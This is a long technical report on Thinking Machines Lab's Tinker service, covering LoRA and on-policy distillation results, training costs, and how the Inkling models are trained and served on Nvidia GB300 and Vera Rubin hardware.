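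The argument can be made exact. The update from one answer is *G* = *S* × *Adv*, where *S* is the change that would make the answer more likely and *Adv* is its advantage. *S* depends on the model and the answer, but not on the scoring rule *R* that the model is supposed to learn. Everything the update conveys about *R* must therefore come through the advantage:

*I*(*G*; *R*) ≤ *H*(*Adv*) ≤ log₂ *k*,

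where the left side is the information *G* carries about *R*, *H* is the information in the advantage, and *k* is the number of different values the advantage can take. A simple right-or-wrong grade conveys about one bit. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which makes at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights, nearly ten times as many.

By the same count, the 5.3 million answers used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, contained at most 5.3 million bits. The lab predicted that an adapter could reproduce that training too, but did not test this.

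Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from its grades, but a small adapter might have room for that much and still be unable to make the required change. Experiments have to show that it can. The lab's reinforcement learning tests used models of about eight billion weights on mathematics, and Inkling 2 Small is more than 70 times that size. Bridgewater's results are encouraging because they came from an adapter on a 235-billion-weight model, but its researchers did not report a full fine-tuning run for comparison.

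### Later tests of LoRA

Later research mostly supports the finding on reinforcement learning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites separate work on a seven-billion-weight Llama model in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on a method that shrinks the trainable part of the model to as little as a single number. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why so little can be enough, since a small adapter loses little when training would change the model in only a few directions anyway. In its measurements on mathematics tasks, reinforcement learning concentrated the adapter's changes in a few directions at every learning rate, whereas supervised training spread them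 out at moderate rates.

LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning exactly. With the training method in *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while training 1.3 percent as many weights. The shortfall is less than one problem on the 30-problem exam. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) makes a more cautious claim than the lab does, that LoRA matches full fine-tuning "in certain cases," and notes that researchers understand its behavior in reinforcement learning less well than in supervised training.

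The clearest contrary result comes from supervised training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods at recognizing unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6 percent and LoRA 82.6. The researchers had fixed the learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4, more than the 2-point gap between them. The experiment therefore shows that a customer who guesses the learning rate can lose more performance with an adapter, but not that adapters learn less when the rate is well chosen.

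The study also supports the finding by Schulman's team at the lab that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In the study's prompt-safety tests, the best rates differed by exactly a factor of ten. The lab can't adequately explain why. Tinker includes a function that adjusts the rate, because customers who reuse their full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works badly. Hugging Face, whose software libraries many AI developers use, has published instructions for repeating the lab's experiments without Tinker.

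### On-policy distillation

In reinforcement learning, each answer teaches the model very little, so training needs little capacity but many answers. *On-Policy Distillation*, by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (October 2025), describes a method that takes less compute, for cases where another model can already do the task. "On-policy" means that the model being trained, the student, writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and "distillation" means that it learns from another model, the teacher.

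In the usual form of distillation, the student imitates answers the teacher wrote, so it practices only in situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no practice recovering. The lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, and reinforcement learning to playing many games without a coach and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade each of the student's own moves.

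The grade for each token is

reward = log *p*<sub>teacher</sub> − log *p*<sub>student</sub>,

where both probabilities apply to the token the student actually wrote. If the student gave a token 60 percent and the teacher would have given it 6 percent, the reward is about −2.3. If the two agree, it is zero. Bridgewater's penalty used the same difference, averaged over an answer and combined with an ordinary reward. On Tinker, a customer who already has a reinforcement learning script can make the switch with a change of about one line, because `forward_backward` accepts a separate advantage for each token. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. It only reads the student's answer once to work out the probabilities, which is much cheaper than generating text.

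The lab tested the method on an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Supervised training on 400,000 examples brought the model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent. The lab extrapolated from the supervised run and estimated that supervised training alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70 percent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed one-ninth of the computing if the examples already existed, and about one-thirtieth if a teacher had to write them first. The lab called the 2 million figure optimistic, and if further examples would have helped less than it assumed, the saving in computing was larger.

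The Qwen team had earlier published a comparison of on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, starting from similar models. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6 percent on the same exam after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent after 1,800.

The lab's largest figure, a 50- to 100-fold saving in computing, applies only when a trained teacher model already exists. The team trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model, which caught up in fewer than ten steps. The lab's interpretation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy to another model afterwards takes little. An insurer with no model that can tell seepage from a leak would still have to run the search.

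For such a customer, the method is more useful for restoring abilities that a model has lost in training. The lab trained another eight-billion-weight Qwen3 on its internal documents to make a company assistant. Training on the documents alone raised the share of questions about the company that the model answered correctly from 18 to 43 percent, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 85 to 45 percent. With 30 percent ordinary chat data mixed in, the model scored 79 percent on following instructions and 36 percent on company questions. The lab then trained it further with the original model as the teacher, using prompts unrelated to the documents, and the scores rose to 83 and 41 percent.

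That teacher is always available because it is the base model the customer started with. An insurer could alternate between training on new claims and restoring the abilities that training had damaged. Using an adapter alone did not prevent this damage in the lab's test. The model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Adapters did benefit from on-policy distillation in the mathematics experiment, where a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13 percent after large-scale supervised training but by 6 percent after distillation.

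The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all used on-policy distillation, and later research has found several ways it can fail. The lab had called the teacher's grades "unhackable", meaning that a student can get a good grade only by producing answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true by definition, but a teacher can assign high probability to bad answers. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one teacher's grades favored overlong, repetitive answers, and its student collapsed into producing them. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points with a different teacher, whose grades favored short and correct answers. A customer should therefore check the student's answers against a measure that doesn't come from the teacher.

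A stronger teacher isn't necessarily a better one either. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model with a series of teachers. The most capable one failed because its habits were too different from the student's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the teacher must have abilities the student has not encountered in its training, which a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee.

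Long answers are another difficulty. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that the teacher becomes less certain about the next token as the student's text grows longer, so its corrections weaken just as errors accumulate. They address this by rewarding tokens that keep the teacher confident at the following step. This raised a seven-billion-weight student's scores by 2.57 points on average, and by 4.92 points on a competition test with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The problem would hardly affect the insurer's short decisions, but it could affect an agent that works for hours.

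### What a small job costs

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* confirms TrustList's price of $1.50 per million training tokens for Inkling 2 Small in mid-November 2026, for inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Training cost $3.00 per million tokens for inputs of up to 256,000. Processing a prompt cost 30 cents per million tokens, or 3 cents if the prompt was cached, and generating text cost $1.00.

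One supervised pass over the insurer's claims processes 60 million tokens. For a reinforcement learning job, suppose the insurer picks 2,000 difficult claims and has the model write eight answers to each, using 1,000 tokens per answer for the reasoning and decision. The model then writes 16 million tokens but trains on 59.2 million, because each answer is paired with its claim for training. The table gives the cost of both jobs at list prices, assuming the service caches each claim after reading it once.

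| Base model | Weights, total and active | Training price per million tokens | Supervised pass | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B, all active | $1.46 | $88 | $103 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B, 17B | $1.50 | $90 | $108 |
| Inkling-Small | 276B, 12B | $1.73 | $104 | $133 |
| Inkling | 975B, 41B | $5.61 | $337 | $431 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B, 17B | $6.60 | $396 | $532 |
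| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (256K) | 2.8T, 104B | $32.00 | $1,920 | $2,372 |

On Inkling 2 Small, reinforcement learning costs about twelve times as much per claim as the supervised pass. Writing the answers accounts for only $16 of the $108 bill, while running each claim file through training eight times accounts for about 60 percent. The insurer would therefore save more by trimming the files than by asking for shorter answers.

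The lab says it prices mixture-of-experts models by their active weights, but this explains only part of the difference in prices. Inkling 2 Small and the large Qwen model both use 17 billion weights per token, yet training the Qwen model costs 4.4 times as much. The lab may run its own model more efficiently, or it may accept a lower margin to attract customers to it.

These costs are for one successful run. A customer who tries five learning rates pays for five runs, and the results on prompt safety suggest that this would be worth the cost. Even with five runs, the supervised job would cost only $450 on Inkling 2 Small. Prices can also change. Huynh reported that the price of training the small Qwen3-8B would rise from 40 to 44 cents per million tokens on 17 July 2026, and it was still 44 cents in November.

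### Models on offer and trained weights to take away

Tinker had a waiting list until 12 December 2025, when it opened to everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Its November 2026 list has 23 models, not counting three that the lab had marked for retirement in October. They range from a Qwen model with four billion weights to Kimi-K3.1-Pro with 2.8 trillion. Three are the lab's own Inkling models, and the others come from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), OpenAI and Nvidia. Only Nvidia's four current Nemotron models were temporarily discounted, at half price.

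The lab also retires models from Tinker, and customers can then no longer train or run them there. On 12 June 2026 it retired 19, including every Llama model and the 235-billion-weight Qwen3, the size that Bridgewater had trained. The lab has retired both the student and the teacher model from its own distillation experiment, and it rewrote the published recipe for newer models. Customers who want to keep a trained model after its base model is retired have to download it.

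Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes three kinds of checkpoint, or saved copy: one for resuming training, one for running the model on Tinker, and one for use elsewhere. The lab keeps a checkpoint until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set. The files are small. A sample listing in the lab's *tinker checkpoint* shows a 102-megabyte checkpoint for running a model and a 306-megabyte one for resuming training. The second is three times as large, as expected if it stores two running averages along with each adapter weight.

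A downloaded adapter works only with its base model. The customer can load the two side by side or merge them permanently by adding (α/*r*)*BA* to each original matrix. Thinking Machines Lab explains that merging produces an ordinary model that standard software can run. Anyone can download the base weights for most models on Tinker, so customers can move their checkpoints elsewhere at any time. Inkling 2 Small was an exception at its launch because Thinking Machines Lab had not yet released the weights.

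## Training large models on Nvidia's rack-scale systems

Customers who train an adapter on Tinker leave the base model unchanged, which saves most of the memory and about a third of the arithmetic of full training. When the lab trains the base model itself, every weight can change at every step, so it needs a training system that spreads the model over many GPUs and keeps them all busy. Designing such a system for a particular architecture means deciding which GPU holds which part of the model, routing the heaviest traffic over the fastest links, and writing kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU.

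### Fitting Inkling into a rack

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a 66-layer model that sends each token to 6 of 256 "routed" experts, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. The model has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion for any one token, and the 250 unused routed experts account for the difference. Dividing that difference by 250 gives 3.74 billion weights per routed expert, summed over all the layers. The 256 routed experts together hold about 956 billion weights, or 98 percent of the model, so their placement determines where nearly all the weights are stored.

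The next constraint is memory. The lab lists eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs as enough to hold Inkling's two terabytes of weights and run the model, but training needs far more memory. As in full fine-tuning, the gradient and the two running averages kept by Adam, the most common update method, add nearly 12 terabytes. A typical setup also stores a four-byte master copy of each weight to record very small changes. The total is 18 bytes per weight, or 17.6 terabytes for Inkling. A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, for a total of 20.7 terabytes, so one copy of the model in training would nearly fill it.

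The lab used Adam for only some of Inkling's weights. For the large matrices it used a newer method called Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two and so saves almost four terabytes. Muon has to process a whole matrix at once, so if the system has split a matrix across several GPUs, it must gather the slices for every update. Storing entire experts on a single GPU avoids this step.

Developers can divide the work of training a large model in several ways, and most large runs combine them. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes six that Miles, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, supports for Inkling.

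| What the system divides | What each GPU holds | What has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A full set of weights or its share of one, with its own examples | Gradients, once per step |
| Pipeline | A block of consecutive layers | Each token's vector, where one block ends and the next begins |
| Tensor | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Sequence | Some of the tokens, for the small operations between large matrices | Those tokens' vectors, several times per layer |
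| Expert | Some of the experts | Each token's vector, to its chosen experts and back |
| Context | Part of a long input | Information about earlier tokens, at each attention layer |

The speed of the links between GPUs determines which of these can cross from one rack to another. Inside a GB300 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Each GPU's network link to other racks carries 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth as much. The slower link is fast enough for gradients. If each rack held a full copy of Inkling, every GPU would have to send about 108 gigabytes of gradients per step, which would take roughly one second. Much of that data can be sent while the GPU is still working on earlier layers.

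### Why experts strain the network

Expert traffic is harder to handle because it occurs in every layer that has experts, and the next layer can't start until it finishes. These are the steps for one token in one layer.

1. The GPU that holds the token's vector scores the 256 routed experts and picks six.
2. It sends a copy of the vector to each GPU that holds one of the six.
3. Those GPUs run their experts and send back six result vectors.
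4. The first GPU adds the results together, along with those of the two shared experts, weighting each by its score.

As a rough estimate of the data involved, suppose the vector has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or 16 kilobytes. Sending six copies out and six results back moves 197 kilobytes per layer. Over 66 layers, that makes 13 megabytes per token, a slight overestimate because some layers have no experts. The backward half of training sends the same amount again in reverse, for a total of 26 megabytes.

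The traffic per second depends on how fast the GPUs compute. Each token needs about 6 × 41 billion, or 246 billion, operations. A GB300 GPU can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, but real training runs reach only part of that. Judging by the GPU-hours it published, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model at about 35 percent of its chips' sixteen-bit peak. At 35 percent of its peak, a GB300 GPU would process around 3,560 tokens and send 92 gigabytes of expert traffic per second.

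That would take up 92 percent of the network link but only about 10 percent of NVLink. If the GPU alternated between computing and communicating, it would spend nearly half its time waiting for the network, compared with about 9 percent for NVLink. These results scale with the assumed vector size, but the ninefold difference between the links doesn't depend on it.

Developers without such racks can reduce the traffic in other ways. DeepSeek trained V3 on machines that linked only eight GPUs by NVLink, so it restricted each token to experts in at most four machines. This saved network capacity, but the cluster's wiring then limited which experts could work together. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling's expert design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, although LMSYS mentions no such restriction in its description of Inkling's router. The lab would have had less need for one with 72 GPUs on fast links.

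The shared experts add no traffic of this kind if every GPU keeps its own copy, and each GPU can run them while it waits for the routed results.

A rack's 72 GPUs can't divide 256 experts evenly. A natural arrangement puts four experts per layer on each of 64 GPUs and leaves the other eight as spares or for other work. If one expert receives twice its usual share of tokens, its GPU has 25 percent more expert work than the rest, and the other 63 have to wait for it. Inkling's router therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score when it picks six experts for a token. Training lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Adding a penalty to the loss is more common and also balances the load, but it pulls the model slightly away from predicting the next token.

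The lab's newer model probably depends on fast links even more than Inkling does. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* lists 48 layers and 384 experts, with 8 chosen per token. A token therefore makes 384 trips to experts across the 48 layers, compared with 396 in Inkling, but the model does only 41 percent as much arithmetic per token. Unless its vectors are much narrower than Inkling's, it generates more traffic per second of computing.

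### A worked layout on 48 GPUs

The most detailed public account of how to divide the lab's Inkling model for training comes from the developers of Miles, who built their Inkling support with three of the lab's engineers. They ran reinforcement learning on all 975 billion weights using 12 machines with four GB300 GPUs each. In its announcement of Inkling, the lab did not describe its own layout, which may differ, particularly for pre-training.

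Miles splits the layers into three consecutive blocks, which would be 22 layers each if the division is even. Within a block, it spreads the experts over eight GPUs, so each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. It keeps two copies of this arrangement to process different examples, which uses all 48 GPUs (3 × 8 × 2). Miles also splits the attention matrices four ways. By the count above, each GPU holds about 40 billion expert weights, which take up 80 of its 288 gigabytes before any gradients or averages are stored.

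The total still doesn't fit on the 48 GPUs, which have 13.8 terabytes of memory between them. The run used Adam, which by the same estimate needs 17.6 terabytes for a single copy. Miles therefore moves the running averages and other update data back and forth between the GPUs and disks inside each machine. This doesn't change the result of each update, but the disks are much slower than GPU memory. A full rack would have reduced the shortage, but it would have taken several racks to hold everything in GPU memory.

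Reinforcement learning also requires the model to write answers, and for that the team used a different layout, with matrices sliced eight ways and experts spread over 16 GPUs. After every training step, Miles has to rearrange the new weights from one layout into the other and send them across. This took 49.4 seconds when all the weights had changed, but 2.5 seconds when only a LoRA adapter had. Over 450 steps, the length of the team's adapter run, these transfers would take about six hours for the full weights and 19 minutes for an adapter. The training step itself was also shorter with an adapter, taking 85 percent as long as in full training.

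### Kernels for an unusual model

A model with a standard design can use kernels that Nvidia and others have already tuned. Inkling departs from the standard design in several places, and each departure needed new code. One is a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

*y<sub>t,c</sub>* = *x<sub>t,c</sub>* + *w<sub>c,0</sub>x<sub>t,c</sub>* + *w<sub>c,1</sub>x<sub>t−1,c</sub>* + *w<sub>c,2</sub>x<sub>t−2,c</sub>* + *w<sub>c,3</sub>x<sub>t−3,c</sub>*,

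where *x<sub>t,c</sub>* is number *c* in the vector of token *t* and the *w* are learned weights.

The convolution takes very little arithmetic, but it happens four times in every layer, or 264 times per pass through the model. Each time, a simple implementation would start a separate kernel, read the vectors from memory and write them back. A GPU can spend longer on these steps than on the calculation. In two of the four places, the convolution comes right after the GPUs add up their partial results. LMSYS' engineers merged the addition and the convolution into one kernel for serving, and also merged the next two operations for generating answers. The merged kernel ran 2.1 to 3.6 times as fast as the separate steps and raised the whole system's throughput by 5 to 8 percent. The throughput gain is the better measure of this kind of work's value, and engineers achieve large gains by combining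 many such improvements.

Training needs a second kernel to calculate the gradient, and it raises problems that serving doesn't. Trainers pack several short examples into one long sequence to avoid wasting space, so the kernel must not use the last tokens of one example when it processes the first tokens of the next. When the system divides a sequence among GPUs, the first three tokens in each GPU's part depend on tokens held on other GPUs. Miles gathers the whole sequence before the convolution and redistributes it afterwards, so a design choice that in theory adds almost no overhead requires extra communication.

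Inkling's way of tracking the distance between tokens was another case. The simplest implementation builds a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, or 67 million entries per attention unit for an 8,192-token sequence. In LMSYS' test, Inkling's learned corrections cover only the nearest 1,024 positions, so a compact table needs 8.4 million entries. Miles used a kernel that looks up entries in the compact table as it goes. On a GB300, this ran attention about five times as fast and used about a fifth of the peak memory, compared with a reference version built on Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a general-purpose library that worked but was a poor fit for this model.

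### What the lab has disclosed about its training runs

Thinking Machines Lab calls Inkling its "first major training effort" and says it trained the model on GB300 NVL72 systems. During pre-training on 45 trillion tokens, the lab tied weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight toward zero, to the square of the learning rate. It found that this kept the overall size of the weights stable. The lab doesn't say in the announcement how many GPUs it used or for how long.

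Post-training began with supervised training on synthetic data from open-weight models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. This stage used a small part of the computing, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, tool use and other tasks.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, divides a reinforcement learning system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. The generator produces "rollouts", each a prompt with the model's answer. The environment scores the rollouts, and the trainer uses them to train the model. In the simplest arrangement, the three parts take turns. But if most answers in a batch take one minute and a few take twenty, nearly all the generator's GPUs sit idle for 19 minutes while the trainer waits.

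The lab used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which the generator starts new answers before the slowest ones finish and the trainer uses whichever answers are ready. Some answers therefore come from slightly outdated weights. The probability ratio in Tinker's reinforcement learning loss corrects for the same problem, as long as the old and new weights don't differ too much.

Under the heading "RL at scale", the lab reports more than 30 million rollouts in two long continuous runs. It measured progress by a combined score on reasoning tests kept out of training, including AIME and other public benchmarks. The score rose log-linearly throughout, meaning that each doubling of the amount of training added about the same number of points. It is encouraging that the method was still working at the end, but each further gain of the same size requires twice as much additional training as the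 one before, which partly explains why a lab would want far more computers.

The lab did not give the average rollout length. If it was 20,000 tokens, generating and training on all the rollouts would have taken about 2 percent as much arithmetic as pre-training. The share of GPU time would have been larger, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU's computing capacity idle.

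Inkling-Small started training after Inkling, also on GB300 racks, with a revised mix of data. The lab used on-policy distillation from Inkling for part of post-training, then continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two more weeks.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes Inkling 2 Small's improvement to changes at every stage, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". "Unified" suggests that one run covered skills that developers often train separately. Such a run would have mixed short answers with coding tasks that go on for hours, and uneven lengths make asynchronous training worthwhile.

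### What Vera Rubin changes

Nvidia announced detailed specifications for Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. The table compares them with Nvidia's figures for GB300 NVL72. All are peak values for one GPU. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | none |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 2.8× |
| NVLink, each direction | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2× |
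| Network link, each direction | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 2× |
| Sixteen-bit arithmetic | 2.5 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 1.6× |
| Four-bit arithmetic for training | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 2.3× |

The new rack has no more GPU memory than the old one, so a model of Inkling's size would take up just as much of it. The extra memory bandwidth helps most in serving, where a GPU rereads weights for every token it generates. Nvidia emphasizes serving in a note on the platform, which describes how delays add up when an AI agent makes hundreds of requests in one session.

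How much faster Thinking Machines Lab can train models depends largely on the number format. If it stays with sixteen-bit arithmetic, each GPU is at most 1.6 times as fast. The larger gain requires training in four bits. The lab has already trained most of the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, a model with 26.4 billion weights, in Nvidia's four-bit NVFP4 format, but that success doesn't guarantee that a model 40 times as large would train as well.

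Faster arithmetic also makes communication a problem again. At 20 percent of Rubin's four-bit peak, a GPU would process about 28,000 tokens per second through a model like Inkling and send 740 gigabytes of expert traffic per second, nearly four times what the network link can carry and about 40 percent of the NVLink capacity. Sending vectors in eight bits instead of sixteen would halve this traffic. The fast links inside the rack would still be essential, but they would no longer have much spare capacity.

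Vera Rubin was on sale by late 2026, and Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's expected sales at $20 billion for the third quarter. But the lab's racks were not due until early 2027.

### What a gigawatt could train

What the promised gigawatt could do depends on how many GPUs it can power. The estimate of about 196,000, based on the Japanese site, implies 366 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, networking and everything else. That estimate may be too low if the site has power in reserve. Assuming a rack draws 200 kilowatts and the rest of the site adds 30 percent, a gigawatt could power about 277,000 GPUs. The calculation below uses 200,000.

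The other estimate is how long those GPUs would need to repeat Inkling's pre-training, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35 percent of the sixteen-bit peak,

time ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ / (200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 39,000 seconds,

or about 11 hours. With 20 percent utilization it would be 19 hours, and with 277,000 GPUs at 40 percent about seven.

Nobody could run the job in 11 hours, because the model has to finish one step before it starts the next, and each step can usefully include only so many tokens. At 100 million tokens per step, the run would take 450,000 steps, leaving less than a tenth of a second for each. As a measure of capacity, the estimate means that the same GPUs could do nearly 200 times the arithmetic of Inkling's pre-training over 90 days, whether for one much larger model or for many experiments, reinforcement learning runs and customers' jobs.

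Under the same assumptions, pre-training Inkling on GB300 hardware would take about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which 68 racks could complete in a month. The lab would need only a few percent of the promised capacity to train another model like Inkling. A gigawatt makes sense if the lab plans to train much larger models, or if Tinker and serving customers' models grow to need most of that capacity.

### What the companies have published about joint engineering

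The March announcement promised an effort to design training and serving systems, but more of the public information since then is about serving than training. The lab published a four-bit version of Inkling for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia's documentation includes instructions for serving it on GB300 racks with two open-source programs. In its catalog entry for Inkling, Nvidia writes that it neither owns nor developed the model. This is standard wording for other companies' models, so it doesn't rule out that Nvidia helped with the engineering.

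None of these documents describes a training system the two companies designed together. The lab's announcement of Inkling names ten hosting and software partners. Nvidia isn't one of them, though the announcement mentions it as the maker of the hardware and the number format. LMSYS credits its own team and the lab's engineers for the reinforcement learning system, and the hosting company Modal for a related model, but nobody from Nvidia. Companies often keep such work private, and Nvidia engineers commonly help large customers without publishing anything about it.

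Inkling also came too early to be a good test of the partnership. The lab released it only 18 weeks after the March announcement and trained it on hardware that Nvidia was already selling. The lab had probably settled the model's design and much of its training software before the joint effort could have contributed. A model trained on the Vera Rubin racks would be the first real evidence of what the two companies can design together.

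## Serving customized and live models on Nvidia hardware

For each request, a server running a customized model processes the prompt and then generates the answer. Each step runs into a different limit of the GPU.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the GPU can process its tokens together and use each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of them. Suppose the home insurer sends a prompt containing its 200,000-token manual followed by a claim. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token, so Inkling, with 41 billion active weights, needs 2 × 41 billion × 200,000, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations to read the manual, not counting attention. Eight GB300 GPUs would take 0.8 seconds to do this arithmetic at their sixteen-bit peak,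 but only 0.03 seconds to fetch every weight in the model once.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, the stage in which the model writes its output. The model can't start on a token until it has the previous one, so with one user, the GPUs have to fetch 41 billion weights, or 82 gigabytes at two bytes each, for each token. The eight GPUs can together fetch 64 terabytes per second, so this takes 1.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 4 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

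Thinking Machines Lab calculates the maximum speed of its laptop-sized Inkling 2 Mini from memory bandwidth alone. The model runs its middle layers three times per token, which raises the number of weights it fetches for each token from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion. At two bytes per weight and 614 gigabytes per second, it can generate at most 57 tokens per second, compared with 90 if it ran those layers only once.

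Servers get more out of each fetch by answering several requests together. In a dense model, one fetch of the weights serves the whole batch. A mixture-of-experts model gains less, because different tokens need different experts. If *n* tokens each picked 6 of Inkling's 256 experts at random, the number of experts in use in a layer would average

256 × (1 − (1 − 6/256)*ⁿ*).

For 32 tokens that is 136 experts, more than half. The GPUs would fetch about 13 times as many weights as for one token and produce 32 times as many tokens. They would fetch fewer weights per token, but the reduction would be far less than 32-fold.

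### Fitting the weights into memory

Thinking Machines Lab lists either eight B300 GPUs or sixteen of the older H200s for the two-terabyte, sixteen-bit version of Inkling. The lab's four-bit version stores weights in Nvidia's NVFP4 format.

NVFP4's four-bit numbers can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To cover the range of real weights, the format divides them into groups of sixteen and stores an eight-bit scaling factor for each group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, the factor is about 0.02, and that weight is stored as 6. A weight of 0.04 is stored as 2 and keeps its value. A weight of 0.10 would be 5, which the format can't represent, so it is rounded to 0.08 or 0.12.

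One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group. Nvidia chose groups of sixteen, half the size used in the similar MXFP4 format, to limit this loss of precision.

The scaling factors bring the average to 4 + 8/16, or 4.5, bits per weight, which would make Inkling 548 gigabytes. The model card lists a requirement of 600 gigabytes, and Nvidia's Dynamo documentation puts the files at about 592. According to the team behind vLLM, an open-source serving program, only the routed experts are in NVFP4, which explains most of the difference. Those experts hold about 956 billion weights, or 538 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each. The other 19 billion weights stay at sixteen bits and add 37 gigabytes. Extra layers that Inkling uses for drafting, also at sixteen bits, may account for much of the remaining 17 gigabytes.

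Keeping those 19 billion weights at full size takes little extra memory, but it slows the model more than one would expect from the file size, because the model uses nearly all of them for every token and any one expert only seldom. By the same count, the GPUs fetch about 50 gigabytes per token from the four-bit version, compared with 82 from the sixteen-bit one. The four-bit version therefore has 61 percent of the sixteen-bit version's memory traffic, though it needs only 30 percent of the memory.

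Accuracy is the likely reason for the choice. In its account of four-bit training, Nvidia also applies NVFP4 to the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts, and keeps attention at higher precision. Attention uses an exponential function to turn its scores into attention weights, which magnifies small rounding errors.

The four-bit (NVFP4) version runs on four B300s or eight H200s. Two B300s have 576 gigabytes of memory between them, which is just too little. A B300 can multiply four-bit numbers directly, while an H200 stores the weights in four bits and converts them to sixteen before each multiplication. On the H200, NVFP4 therefore saves memory and speeds up writing output, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic that limits how fast the model reads a prompt.

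It is hard to tell how much accuracy the lab lost by going to four bits. The model card gives Inkling 77.2 percent on MMAU, an audio test, and 73.5 on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a test with images. In vLLM's tests, the reference four-bit version scored 75.5 and 70.0. But the settings may have differed, and a gap of two or three points could be noise, since two programs running the same four-bit weights scored 26.7 and 29.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

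Smaller models need much less hardware. The deployment table in Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists Inkling-Small at 180 gigabytes in NVFP4, which fits on one B300.

### What the attention design saves

A server has to hold a KV cache as well as the model's weights. In each attention layer, the model compares the current token with earlier ones. The cache stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key to compare against and a value weighted by how well the key matches, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

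Inkling limits cache growth by restricting most of its layers to a sliding window of the last 512 tokens. Every five sliding-window layers are followed by one "global" layer that attends to the whole context, for a total of 55 sliding-window layers and 11 global ones. A sliding-window layer can discard whatever leaves its window, so its cache stops growing. *RAttention* (2025) aimed to preserve this constant memory use while adding a compressed record of the discarded tokens. Inkling has no such record, so it depends on its global layers for anything further back.

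The saving can be calculated from the dimensions that Raschka and vLLM give. Each global layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. That is 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or 45 kilobytes across the 11 global layers. A full context of about a million tokens therefore takes up 47 gigabytes, compared with 283 gigabytes if all 66 layers were global. The sliding-window layers need about a quarter of a gigabyte in total, even if they store twice as many keys and values per token as the global layers.

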